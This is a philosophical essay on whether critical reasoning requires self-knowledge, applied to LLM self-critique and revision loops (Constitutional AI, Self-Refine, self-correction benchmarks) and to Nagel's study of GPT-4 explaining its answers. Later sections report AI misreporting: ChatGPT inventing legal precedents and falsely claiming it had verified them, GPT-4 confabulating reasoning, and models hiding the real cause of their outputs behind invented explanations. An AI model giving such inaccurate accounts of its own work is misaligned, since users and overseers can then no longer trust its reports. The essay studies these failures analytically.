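Alex Byrne has proposed a form of empiricism that seems to escape the objection about brute error. It builds on Gareth Evans's observation that if someone asks whether you believe there will be a third world war, you answer by thinking about world affairs and not about yourself. According to Byrne, people then follow a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p. The rule looks odd, since most facts are not things that any given person believes. But following it requires taking p to be true, and so believing p. Someone who wrongly thinks that war is coming, and infers that they believe it, therefore has a true belief about their own mind. The rule works only for oneself, because what I take to be true is no guide to what someone else believes. Sorgiovanni concedes that his objection may not apply to Byrne's view.

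Winokur (2021), in *Knowing and Expressing Ourselves*, argues that the rule cannot explain how people come to know their beliefs. One difficulty is that inference takes time, so a belief could lapse before the thinker reaches the conclusion about it. Byrne thinks the step is too short for this to matter. Winokur replies that some beliefs are very short-lived, such as a belief about how far away a moving object is. If one of those lapsed during the inference, the thinker would make a false judgement about their own mind through no fault of their own. This should trouble anyone who shares Burge's standard.

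The gap would close if drawing an inference meant holding premise and conclusion in mind together. Many philosophers hold a similar view, that a person infers one thing from another only if they take the premise to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. But this requirement creates a worse problem for Byrne. The defendant's guilt neither entails that the juror believes the defendant is guilty nor makes it likely that she does. The only support she could see is that the self-ascription must be true because she believes the premise, and to see that, she must already know what the inference was supposed to tell her. Byrne rejects the requirement, arguing that reasoning can be much less demanding. If so, the inference is possible, but the gap between premise and conclusion remains, and so does the question of how inferring something differs from merely being caused to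 think it.

Byrne's rule also applies only to someone who takes p to be true, not to someone who merely finds p written down. If a juror finds "he is guilty" in her notebook and concludes that she believes it, she is relying on observation. She could be wrong, because she may have changed her mind since or been copying out the prosecutor's speech.

### Reconsidering whether p

All these positions assume that a reviewer must think about its own beliefs. *Why Critical Reasoning Might Not Require Self-knowledge* questions whether a critical reasoner must be conscious of the attitudes it applies norms to, though most of Byrd's doubts there concern control and truth. Published versions of the objection are more specific, and Winokur thinks it may be the one Burge faces most often.

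Peacocke describes a person who comes home, sees no car in the drive and infers that their wife is out. Then they remember that the brakes were faulty and wonder whether she took the car to be repaired. If she did, the empty drive is poor evidence that she is out, since she would have come back by public transport. They reason that she would not have risked driving with bad brakes, and conclude that she is at home. They have questioned an argument, found it weak and changed their mind without needing the thought "I believe that she is out". Peacocke calls this second-tier thought, because it concerns whether one claim supports another as well as how things are in the world.

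Annalisa Coliva goes further and describes someone who can make a judgement, give evidence for it and withdraw it when the evidence fails, but who cannot answer "Do you believe it?" because she lacks the concept of belief. Winokur (2022), in *Self-Knowledge and Interpersonal Reasoning*, discusses this alongside similar claims by Robert Brandom and Ladislav Koreň. Brandom thinks that a whole community could give and ask for reasons without having the word "I". Koreň thinks that a practical command of words such as "no", "but" and "so" would be enough.

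Even if the person in Peacocke's example must know what they are doing, they can know it without thinking of themselves as adjusting their beliefs. As they see it, they are finding out where their wife is.

A further objection is that even people who do think about their beliefs gain little by it. David Owens compares the judgement that one ought to give up a belief to an idle wheel, since someone who appreciates the reasons has what they need to be moved by them. Winokur makes a related point with the example of Evelyn, who believes her country is safe from a fascist takeover and comes to see that her evidence points the other way. If she adds "I ought not to believe this", she only records what she has already seen. A friend who told her he had evidence against her belief would add something, because he might know things she doesn't. Sorgiovanni would insist that Evelyn's verdict is itself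 a reason for her to change her mind. But he grants that first-order evidence can make a belief reasonable on its own, so the verdict is only a second source of the same result.

### What a defender of Burge says is missing

Burge replies that a critical reasoner can't review only arguments or other people, but must also apply its standards to its own commitments. This requirement doesn't yet bring in self-knowledge. The person in Peacocke's example has just examined one of their own commitments, that an empty drive is a sign of an empty house, by thinking about cars and repairs.

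A better answer starts from cases in which a person reaches a new conclusion but keeps the old belief. Suppose someone concludes that their wife is at home, then a minute later starts cooking dinner for one. Their old belief that she is out is still guiding them. No amount of thought about the brakes would reveal this, because they have already reached the right conclusion about the brakes. They need to recognize that they still believe she is out. Similarly, the detached juror can begin his exercise of imagination only because he notices that his belief has survived.

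Actual reasons raise a similar problem. Perhaps the person really inferred from the dark windows that their wife was out, and the car was an afterthought. Someone thorough would eventually consider the windows too and reach the right answer without knowing which consideration had moved them. But they would not discover that they tend to infer an empty house from dark windows, and they may do it again next week. Steven Levine adds that people can argue about matters such as climate change without mentioning themselves, but have to talk about themselves when someone challenges what they did or what they claim to have seen.

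On Marcus's more ambitious defence, the person in Peacocke's example has been ascribing beliefs to themselves all along. Reasoning from several premises requires thinking them together, which people sometimes fail to do. In one of Marcus's examples, Bob learns that he must fly to Duluth that afternoon, but spends an angry minute trying to get a bit of eggshell out of a frittata for that evening's supper before he sees that there is no point. He had all the information he needed but had not put it together. If Marcus is right that thinking premises together means attributing them to the same self, nobody could combine the thought about the empty drive with the thought about the faulty brakes without some consciousness of both as their own.

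Examples like Bob's show that premises must be available together, but they don't show that being conscious of the premises as one's own brings them together. A sceptic could say that Bob's anger kept him from connecting two thoughts, and that once it subsided he connected them without using the concept of a self. Coliva's imagined thinker seems coherent for the same reason.

The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that correcting one's conclusions well requires first-person knowledge. The person who came home to an empty drive even seems to meet Burge's definition of critical reasoning, because they assessed a reason as a reason and let that assessment guide them. The defender is left with a narrower claim about reviewing oneself rather than the question one was thinking about. That claim still matters wherever a thinker may not be moved by its own conclusions, or may be mistaken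 about what moved it.

### What to expect of a system that revises well

Suppose a system writes that a loan of £2,000 at 5 per cent costs £1,000 a year in interest, then rereads the line and changes the figure to £100. Peacocke and Coliva's objection implies that it didn't need to think about itself to do this. A system with no concept of belief could make the same correction by working out 5 per cent of £2,000. On this view, we should expect the system to correct a stranger's loan calculation just as well, given the same information. If it did better or worse depending on whose work it took the line to be, its access to the arithmetic would not explain the difference.

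Marcus would ask whether the system brought the amount and the rate together as thoughts of its own. He remarks that artefacts can mimic human conversation uncannily well without being reasoners in his sense, so good corrections alone would not persuade him. This protects his position from counterexamples but makes it hard to test.

If Peacocke is right about the order of explanation, the fact that a system's self-ascriptions are useful in revision does not show that it is entitled to them. We would have to find out how its statement "I took the rate to be 50 per cent" is connected to the process that produced the £1,000. Simple statements such as "I believe the interest is £100" are poor evidence either way, because a system that put "I believe" in front of whatever it was prepared to assert would nearly always be right, as Byrne's rule suggests.

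Burge and Sorgiovanni can accept that the system revises well and still say that it treats its earlier work as another person's. This matters when the text is misleading. If someone replaced the working with a different mistake that also leads to £1,000, a system that knew its reasons only from the page would reasonably conclude that it had made that mistake. It would be wrong about its own reasoning without having reasoned badly, and Burge thinks this cannot be the normal case for a critical reasoner. If the system's account of its reasons stayed correct when the page was wrong, that would be evidence of some other source of knowledge, although that source might be a monitoring mechanism of the kind that Gertler allows.

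Gertler would not mind if the system knew its conclusion only by reading it. She would ask whether the £1,000 stops affecting what the system does next. A system that corrects the line and then works out the monthly payments from the old figure resembles the detached juror before he starts his imaginative exercise. It is less clear what she should say about a system that uses the right figure only because it can read its written correction. The correction might be a separate task needed to make the verdict effective, like the juror's exercise, or it might simply be how such a system changes its mind.

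## A model told to criticise and revise its draft

The simplest kind of AI self-critique needs no special training. Someone asks a model for a draft, then criticisms of it, then a better version. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used this loop at the AI company Anthropic to produce training examples, and *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used it to improve a model's answers on the spot. One model writes the draft, the critique and the revision, so this looks like a model reviewing its own reasoning. It is also the kind of self-critique that an outside reader could most easily do instead.

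### How the loop works

Bai and colleagues started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers. In their example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. Software then adds a fixed instruction, the critique request, to the end of the conversation, and the model writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The software adds a second fixed instruction, the revision request, and the model writes a new answer that advises against hacking. The software joins this answer to the user's original question and drops everything in between, so the result looks like an ordinary exchange and can be critiqued and revised again.

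The researchers ran the loop four times per prompt, drawing each time from 16 pairs of requests. They then used the revisions to train a different model from the one that had written the drafts and critiques. This second model had previously only learned to continue text.

The first critique request begins "Identify specific ways in which the assistant's last response is harmful". All 16 requests call the writer of the draft "the assistant", and any "you" means the critic, as in a request for "the strongest argument you could give" against the assistant's response. The model's critiques also refer to the assistant in the third person, and one praises it because "they clearly identify theft as unethical and illegal". This wording doesn't show whether the model treats the draft as its own. A model trained to play the assistant might read "the assistant" as a name for itself, much as a scholar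 writes "the present author", but a critic who had never seen the draft before could follow every one of these instructions.

Madaan and colleagues set out their loop as three formulas:

y₀ = M(p_gen ‖ x)

fb_t = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ y_t)

y_{t+1} = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ y_t ‖ fb_t)

M is the model, x is the task, y_t is the draft after t revisions, fb_t is the feedback on it, and ‖ joins pieces of text end to end. Each p is an instruction, usually with worked examples. The loop stops when the feedback lists nothing left to fix or after four rounds. In the second formula, the model starts from a new context that contains the task and the draft but does not identify the draft's author. For code, the instruction begins "I have some code. Can you give one suggestion to improve readability", which a user might write about anybody's code.

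For the worked examples in mathematics, Madaan and colleagues chose two problems that another model, Codex, had got wrong, and wrote the explanations of the errors themselves. The model therefore learned how to give feedback on its own solutions from human criticism of a different model's work.

### A train that arrives at 12:15

Suppose a user asks when a train arrives if it leaves at 9:40 and takes 2 hours 35 minutes. The model's draft gives 12:05. When the user asks it to look for errors, the model writes that two hours after 9:40 is 11:40 and another 35 minutes makes 12:15, so the draft's answer is ten minutes too early. When the user asks it to revise, it answers 12:15.

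Now suppose that a student wrote the same draft and someone gave it to the model to check.

| Step | The model wrote the draft | A student wrote the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 12:05, from the model's own computation | 12:05, from the student's working |
| Critique request | Find any errors in this answer | The same |
| Critique | 11:40 plus 35 minutes is 12:15 | The same |
| Revision | 12:15 | 12:15 |
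| Effect on the author | The author may have changed its mind | The student still thinks 12:05 until someone tells them |

The arithmetic is the same whoever wrote the answer. Only the first and last rows differ, and those are the ones that matter to Burge, because they concern where the answer came from and whose answer the verdict applies to.

The critique might still come out differently, depending on how the swap is done. If someone pastes the student's line into the user's message, the label and surrounding words change, and so do the model's activations. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) is one attempt to measure how much the apparent author matters. But if someone puts the student's line exactly where the model's draft would have been, the model receives the same text, token for token. Its activations are then the same, apart from rounding, and its critique can differ only by chance.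 So the student's authorship cannot affect the critique unless something in the context reveals it.

The critique shows that 12:05 is wrong, but not which mistake produced it. Someone could misread 2 hours 35 minutes as 2 hours 25 minutes and add correctly, or read the duration correctly and add wrongly. If the model says that the draft "lost ten minutes in the addition", it is guessing, and it would make the same guess about the student. This matters for the condition of actual reasons, because the model can correct the answer without finding out why it was wrong.

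### Does the loop make answers better?

In Madaan and colleagues' tests, having a model criticise and revise its draft helped most where quality was partly a matter of taste. Judges preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue replies to its first ones by 74.6 to 25.4 per cent. In mathematics, GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9 to 93.1 per cent. The difficulty was finding the errors. In 94 per cent of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its mathematical solutions was that everything looked good. The gains in mathematics rose to more than 5 points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong.

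*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested models without that help. The models answered a question, reviewed their answer and then answered again, for up to two rounds. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5 to 91.5 per cent after one round and to 89.0 after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent on a test of common sense, where the wrong options often look plausible and the model seems to have switched to them when asked to reconsider. Earlier studies had reported gains on the same tests, but they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising.

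Huang and colleagues also found that some gains from revision came from a poor first prompt. In one of Madaan and colleagues' tasks, the model had to write sentences using a long list of given words. When Huang and colleagues ran the task with the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put clearer instructions into the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

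They also tried different wordings, some of which address the model as the author. For GPT-4-Turbo, one request referred to "this answer" and another to "your previous answer". After one round of revision, the second wording did better in mathematics, 90.0 per cent against 88.0, and worse on common sense, 74.5 against 81.5. Without any revision the model had scored 91.5 and 84.0. The requests differed in other ways as well, so this is weak evidence about the effect of authorship, but revision still lowered both scores when the model was told that the answer was its own.

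These models are now old, and later results are more mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, a benchmark that compares 11 correction methods on common sense, mathematics and programming, using about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. Averaged over several models, Self-Refine raised accuracy from 86.5 to 91.7 per cent on the school mathematics problems and from 75.1 to 81.8 per cent on a harder set. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 18.6 to 40.7 per cent. GPQA questions normally have four options, so if the models saw them, the starting score was below chance. Part of that gain may therefore have come from something other than criticism, such as answers in a usable format.

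CorrectBench also measured how often correction did harm. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked its drafts by writing and answering questions about them, it corrected 40.8 per cent of its wrong answers but changed 7.5 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. Another method, Reflexion, lowered the average score on school mathematics by 19 points when it had no outside tools. Gains were small for some models trained to reason at length, perhaps because they already check their work before they answer.

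### Correcting an error without noticing it

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which part of the loop fails. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) separates self-correction into detecting that an answer is wrong, locating the error and correcting it. Li gave three models the same 500 fairly complex school mathematics problems, collected the wrong solutions and tested each model on its own mistakes. All three models are well behind current ones.

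| Model | Wrong solutions | Detected as wrong | Corrected without a hint | Corrected with the model's own guess at the error's location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 17 (56.7%) | 5 (16.7%) | 8 (26.7%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 137 (81.5%) | 45 (26.8%) | 26 (15.5%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 15 (10.1%) | 43 (29.1%) | 19 (12.8%) |

Li concludes that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to correct, but the evidence for this is limited. DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors, and the confidence interval for its correction rate runs from 6 to 35 per cent, which includes the rates of both weaker models. Li also writes that hints hurt every model, but DeepSeek-Chat did slightly better with them. The detection scores are also hard to interpret because Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called everything wrong would have scored 100 per cent.

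Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions as wrong, yet gave the right answer for 43 when asked to check and correct them. It must have corrected at least 28 solutions that it did not call wrong when asked to judge them. The first request referred to "this solution" and the second to "your previous solution", so the model may have checked more carefully the second time. A simpler explanation is that it solved the problems again and got different answers. The person in Peacocke's example similarly changes their mind by thinking about the car, but the model may not even notice that its old argument was bad.

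### When revision pays

More recent models can do better when an answer is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested models including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. One task was SAT, a puzzle in which the solver sets variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. A solution can be hard to find but is simple to check. A round of self-correction raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 75.6 to 93.6 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97 to 100. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5's score went from 35.0 to 34.5 per cent. Across 23 kinds of reasoning task, self-correction tended to help more on those that other models had rated easier to verify, with a rank correlation of 0.65.

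The instructions again treat the draft as if anyone could have written it. In the reasoning tasks, Stav and colleagues show the model its own answer under the heading "PROPOSED ANSWER" and tell it not to assume that the answer is right or that it is wrong. This is sensible advice for a referee, and it asks the model to set aside any special standing it might have as the author.

A model can also revise too readily. In Codenames, a word game in which a player gives clues to a partner, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue 98.7 per cent of the time when asked to reconsider, and its score fell. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 models whose weights are public and found that always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. Zhang explains the pattern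 with a formula:

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate

A is the accuracy of the first answers, the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. In mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B started at 17.4 per cent, corrected 35.0 per cent of its wrong answers and made 19.1 per cent of its right answers wrong, so its accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points. A model that started at 95 per cent with the same two rates would lose about 16 points. A reviewer of constant skill can therefore help a weak author and hurt a strong one. The formula also applies to a human editor revising other people's essays.

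### Training a model to grade its own proofs

These loops rely on abilities that a model already has, but developers can also train for self-critique. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to write mathematical proofs. They first trained a verifier, a model that reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. When they asked the proof writer to assess its own proof as it finished writing, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. So they rewarded it for the quality of its assessment as well. If the output has the right format, the reward is:

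R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the writer gave its own proof, and m measures whether the faults the writer listed are real and justify that score. A writer that rates a worthless proof as perfect gets 0. If it rates the proof as worthless and accurately explains why, it gets 0.24. A sound proof with an accurate assessment gets the full 1.

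The trained model could tell its better proofs from its worse ones. When Shao and colleagues had it attempt each of a set of Olympiad problems 32 times, the attempts it scored highest were clearly better than average. With a much larger search, it solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that training can make self-assessment useful in a field where ordinary prompting had failed.

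Unlike Bai and colleagues, Shao and colleagues address the model as the author, and tell it to find problems "in your own (partial) solution". But the reward pushes it towards the score that the verifier would give based only on the problem and the proof, so the model does best by grading its proof as an accurate stranger would. It might draw on something that only the author has, such as a record of which step it was unsure about, but the reward does not require this. The prompt also asks the model to explain why it doubted steps that turned out to be correct. The verifier's prompt contains the same request, so these are doubts a reader could have, and the model need not have had them while writing the proof.

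*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trains a model to judge its own solutions, but presents each one to the model simply as a solution to assess. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a model learned to revise its answers using feedback from a separate verifier, and its first attempts also improved, even with no verifier present. Here criticism did change how the model later answered, but it did so because training adjusted the weights to earn more reward. That is closer to the detached juror's exercises than to a verdict that is itself a reason to think differently.

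### Does the loop use more than the text?

The fourth condition, a non-observational basis, depends on what the reviewer can use besides the text. In Self-Refine, the reviewing model has the task, the draft and its own weights. In Constitutional AI, the critique request comes after the draft in the same conversation, so the model may also be able to use its activations from writing the draft. But, as with the student's line, those activations would be the same if a stranger had written the draft, so the loop keeps no separate record that the model wrote it.

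This doesn't settle the matter, because the model has its weights, which other readers lack. When it rereads its draft, it can recompute much of what went into writing it, as a person rereading an old diary entry may find the original thought coming back. In principle, this could help it understand its reasons better than a stranger could. But none of the results above requires that explanation. The loop works best where anybody could check the answer, and the trained version learns to agree with an outside reader. Bai and colleagues found that their model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, although the revisions were generally less harmful. For their larger models, asking for a revision without a critique worked nearly as well. Such critiques look more like comments written because the prompt asked for them than reports of what led the model to its draft. A model may also correct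 itself without writing any critique, which is a separate problem for anyone who hopes to learn its reasons from what it writes.

A defender can object that this separates the text from the attitude too sharply. When an essayist changes "always" to "often", she reconsiders her belief by reconsidering the sentence that expresses it, rather than searching the sentence for evidence of what she believes. Perhaps the model's draft expresses its attitude in the same way, so that the model reviews the attitude by reviewing the draft. Smolin and Wilder's finding that a model's estimates depend partly on the reasoning it has just written gives this some support. If the text is part of the model's belief, then the model does more than gather evidence about the belief when it reads the text.

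This seems to be the best case for counting the loop as first-person review, but it depends on the draft expressing something the model believes. One way to check is to ask the question about the train many times in fresh sessions. If the model nearly always answers 12:15, the draft was a slip, and the critique only proofread it, correcting the text without changing a belief. If the model nearly always answers 12:05, the draft expressed a stable disposition, and a critique that reaches 12:15 has overturned it, at least for the rest of the conversation.

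Even then, the student's line remains a problem for the defender. Placed where the model's draft would have been, it leads to the same critique and revision, so on this view it would also express the model's attitude. The defender could accept this and say that the model adopts whatever stands in its own turn, as people sometimes adopt an opinion they have read. But a request to find faults in "the assistant's last response" does not require the model to adopt that response, just as a proofreader can correct a sentence without having believed it.

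## GPT-4 explaining a right answer and a wrong one

A reviewer can correct 12:05 to 12:15 without knowing what produced the mistake. But the reviewer does need to know this to meet the condition of actual reasons, and someone who asks a model how it got its answer wants to know what produced that answer. In *Reflection, confabulation, and reasoning*, the philosopher Jennifer Nagel (2024) asked GPT-4 how it got a right answer and how it got a wrong one.

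### Thirty-nine pizzas and sixty-one

Nagel's problem was new, so GPT-4 could not have memorised the answer. In it, Yves is ordering pizza for a basketball tournament with six teams, each with 15 players, a coach and a timekeeper. Three referees and five organisers will eat too. Players eat three slices each, everyone else eats two, and a pizza has eight slices.

GPT-4 solved this by counting 110 people, including 90 players, allowing 270 slices for the players and 40 for the other 20 people, and dividing the total of 310 by eight. The result was 38.75, so Yves needs 39 pizzas. When Nagel asked how it had arrived at 39, GPT-4 repeated these steps in a little more detail.

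In a separate run, Nagel told GPT-4 to answer in one short sentence, and it wrote that Yves should order 61 pizzas. When she asked how it had arrived at 61, its explanation went roughly like this:

1. All 102 team members eat three slices, which makes 306, and the other eight people eat 16 between them. The total is 322 slices, or 41 pizzas. (This is wrong because the coaches and timekeepers eat only two slices.)
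2. There was a mistake in the original computation. The correct calculation is the same one again, and it gives 41.
3. The calculation allowed only one slice per player, so each of the 90 players needs two more. (This is false, since step 1 allowed three.) That adds 23 pizzas, and Yves should order 64.

None of this leads to 61. GPT-4's first total was only two pizzas too high, but its last correction took it far from the right answer.

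Nagel concludes that the steps GPT-4 had written helped it explain 39. It might instead have explained the answer so well just by solving the problem a second time, but when it had given only a one-line answer and had no steps to draw on, it failed to solve the problem while explaining itself. Writing out steps can also help a model reach the answer. PaLM, an older Google model, solved 12.5 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, and 43.0 per cent when researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

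The two runs differ in more than the missing steps, which weakens the comparison. When GPT-4 explained 61, it also had a wrong number in its context, and Nagel suspects that this number spoiled the reasoning that followed. A cleaner test would delete the steps from the successful run, leave the answer 39 in place, and then ask for an explanation. One conversation of each kind also shows only that a model can explain itself well or badly, not how often it does either. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers, and different explanations of them, when it receives the same input twice.

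### No "second-order magic"

Nagel wrote the chapter for *Kornblith and His Critics* (2025), a volume about the American philosopher Hilary Kornblith. Kornblith thinks that reflection, or examining one's own beliefs, does much less good than philosophers suppose. He writes that its result is, far more often than not, "little more than a ratification of the beliefs held prior to reflective evaluation", so people end up more confident but no more accurate.

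Kornblith also argues that people often credit themselves with reasons they never had, which psychologists call confabulation. When someone asks herself why she believes something, he says, she makes an elaborate inference, even though she seems to see the answer directly. He relies partly on Nisbett and Wilson's study, in which shoppers favoured the last of several identical pairs of stockings, though almost all of them denied that position had mattered.

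Some philosophers think that stepping back from a belief gives a person special authority over it. Kornblith replies that there is no "second-order magic". A belief about one's own belief has causes like any other, and bias can distort it too. If he is right that reflection is "almost useless for improving our reliability", the fourth step of Burge's argument, that reviews make our reasoning more reasonable, looks doubtful.

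Nagel had already objected to part of this in 2020, when she reviewed Kornblith's *Second Thoughts and the Epistemological Enterprise* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. She replied that the shoppers had to explain a choice they made without deliberating, whereas people who do deliberate can remember much of what they considered. She also suggested that the shoppers might have reported honestly. They remembered the last pair best, so it may really have seemed slightly better to them when they chose.

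The pizza case supports both Kornblith and his critic. GPT-4 invented an explanation just when it had made a mistake, which Nagel takes to confirm Kornblith's claim that reflection is worst where people most need it. But she thinks its explanation of 39 was not "mere confabulation" if writing out the steps led it to the right answer, because it then correctly identified steps that had made a difference.

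The explanation of 61 does not fit the other half of Kornblith's claim, because GPT-4 abandoned its answer instead of ratifying it. ChatGPT came closer to ratification in the American court case *Mata v. Avianca*. The lawyer Steven Schwartz asked it for precedents, and it invented several. When he asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT, which had no access to Westlaw, wrote that "upon double-checking" it had found that the case did exist and was available in legal databases such as Westlaw.

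Nagel attributes this partly to how language models work. Once a claim is in the context, the model predicts what would plausibly follow it, which is more often a supporting story than a retraction. Human raters also reward chatbots for specific answers over evasive ones. GPT-4 might have accurately replied that it had no record of how it got the answer of 61 pizzas, but both its training text and its later training made a supporting story more likely.

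### Why other people help

If reflection fails so often, it is puzzling that people have the ability at all. Nagel answers that people mostly use it when they give reasons to each other. She draws on the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that people are lazy in producing arguments for their own side but strict in judging other people's. On the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle that most people fail alone, small groups do far better, even when they begin by arguing over two wrong answers.

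Someone who explains a mistaken belief to herself will probably just collect more support for it. If she explains it to others, they can check her steps and find the one that fails. Readers can check GPT-4's explanation of 61 in the same way. They will soon notice that the coaches are eating players' portions, and can then work out that the answer is 39. The explanation is still somewhat useful as an argument to correct, even though it is useless as an account of how GPT-4 reached 61.

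*On The Epistemic Value of Reflection* (Ambardekar, 2024) describes a study in which Trouche and colleagues tried to trick participants into thinking that their own arguments were someone else's. More than half of those who fell for it rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to do so when it was invalid. They judged their reasoning more accurately when they did not recognise it as theirs. So the ownership that Burge's argument requires doesn't make people better at finding mistakes and may make them worse.

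A second model could in principle play the part of the other person, but Nagel has since argued, in the talk *Metacognition and backchannel in conversation*, that it would be a poor substitute. Human listeners constantly signal what they have understood, with sounds such as "mhm" and "huh?". Language models are bad at this, which makes conversations with them less useful as a source of knowledge, and conversations between two models much less useful.

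### Remembering the steps or reading notes

GPT-4's explanation of 39 seems to meet the condition of giving the actual reasons for an answer. As far as anyone can tell from the text, it lists the steps that led to 39. It leaves out GPT-4's training and activations, but people also leave out their neurons when they explain their reasoning.

The explanation of 61 fails the condition, because the text contained only the question and the answer. Some process in GPT-4's activations led to 61, but GPT-4 did not write that process down, and its explanation did not recover it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether developers could train models to describe such processes, and whether a model might describe its own better than other models could. If so, that would be a step towards first-person knowledge.

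A reviewer can fail this condition and still find the right answer, as in Peacocke's example of the empty drive. Ambardekar imagines a detective who suspects the butler out of racial prejudice, asks himself what his reasons are, invents some respectable ones and is satisfied. Another detective goes back to the evidence instead and sees that someone framed the butler. Similarly, a better model than GPT-4 could have worked out 39 from the beginning without learning where 61 came from.

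Nagel compares GPT-4's explanation of 39 to the report of a person who has just solved a problem and recalls how she did it. But GPT-4 looks more like someone reading a stranger's notes. A person remembers the steps because she took them, and normally nobody else can look them up in her memory. Anyone with the transcript could have explained 39 exactly as GPT-4 did, and if someone had replaced its steps with another valid route to 39, GPT-4 would presumably have described that route as its own.

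But a stranger's notes record thinking done elsewhere, whereas GPT-4 used its written steps to reach the answer. Each line was part of the input from which it produced the next. GPT-4 is probably most like a person who finds her own long division the next morning and no longer remembers doing it. She can say correctly how she got the answer, because the working on the page did produce it, but she knows this only by reading it, as her teacher could. The explanation of 39 gives the right reasons, but the fourth condition requires that GPT-4 know them other than by reading, and nothing suggests that it did.

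A model's explanation may omit even steps that are written in its reasoning trace. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Each list had an item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein. The researchers then inserted, at the start of the model's reasoning trace, a reason to leave that item out. Some reasons were plausible, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had exploited Einstein's name, and others were extreme, such as "I hate human". With these insertions, the models included the expected item in only 7 to 44 per cent of lists, depending on the model and the kind of reason.

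Hao and colleagues asked the models why they had left the item out. The models gave the inserted reason in 1 to 18 per cent of cases when it was extreme, and in 14 to 71 per cent when it was plausible. Otherwise they gave unrelated reasons, such as wanting a more diverse list. One of the replies that admitted the influence described an instruction in the model's private thinking, so in that case at least, a record of the influence was still available.

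Hao and colleagues think the models conceal the reason, and report that activation patterns linked to deception and flattery were strong when the models made up explanations. The gap between plausible and extreme reasons also suggests that models avoid reasons that sound bad. But *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that transcripts alone cannot settle such questions. A model produces its explanation in a separate computation, which may never use what drove the answer, or may use it without putting it into words. The explanation would omit the reason in either case.

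### Newer models and their mistakes

Today's models are far better than GPT-4 at arithmetic, and the strongest would probably answer 39 even in one line. They also usually do their working in a reasoning trace, which may no longer be available to them when a user asks about it. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares how providers treat the trace from earlier turns. Anthropic's servers remove it, DeepSeek's interface ignores it, and OpenAI's keeps it as long as the conversation stays within one family of models. When the researchers deleted all earlier reasoning from long tasks that used software tools, one model's success rate fell by 51.3 percentage points, while another's rose by 3.9.

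A newer model that explains its answer of 39 after losing the trace is therefore in a position like GPT-4's after it answered 61, with only its final answer to go on. It will probably give a perfect explanation, because it can solve the problem again, but it will be explaining a new solution, which may not be the one that produced the answer. A good explanation is therefore weaker evidence that a model knows its own reasons when the model is better at the task.

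Some recent studies compare a model's explanations with what it does in other cases, a test that is harder to pass by solving the problem again. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit an input so that their own prediction would change. Larger models succeeded much more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gave models' explanations to other models, which had to predict how the first models would behave. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But one model explained a decision about whether to swerve around pedestrians, then acted against its explanation when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation.

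Newer models generally describe their own behaviour better, but this may not hold when they are wrong. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) tested models on deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. Claude 4.6's explanations were much more faithful to what its decision depended on when the decision was right than when it was wrong, with a gap of about 0.47 on the study's measure. Kornblith's theory predicts this pattern. However, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 showed almost no gap, and Claude's shrank to 0.09 when the prompt included worked examples.

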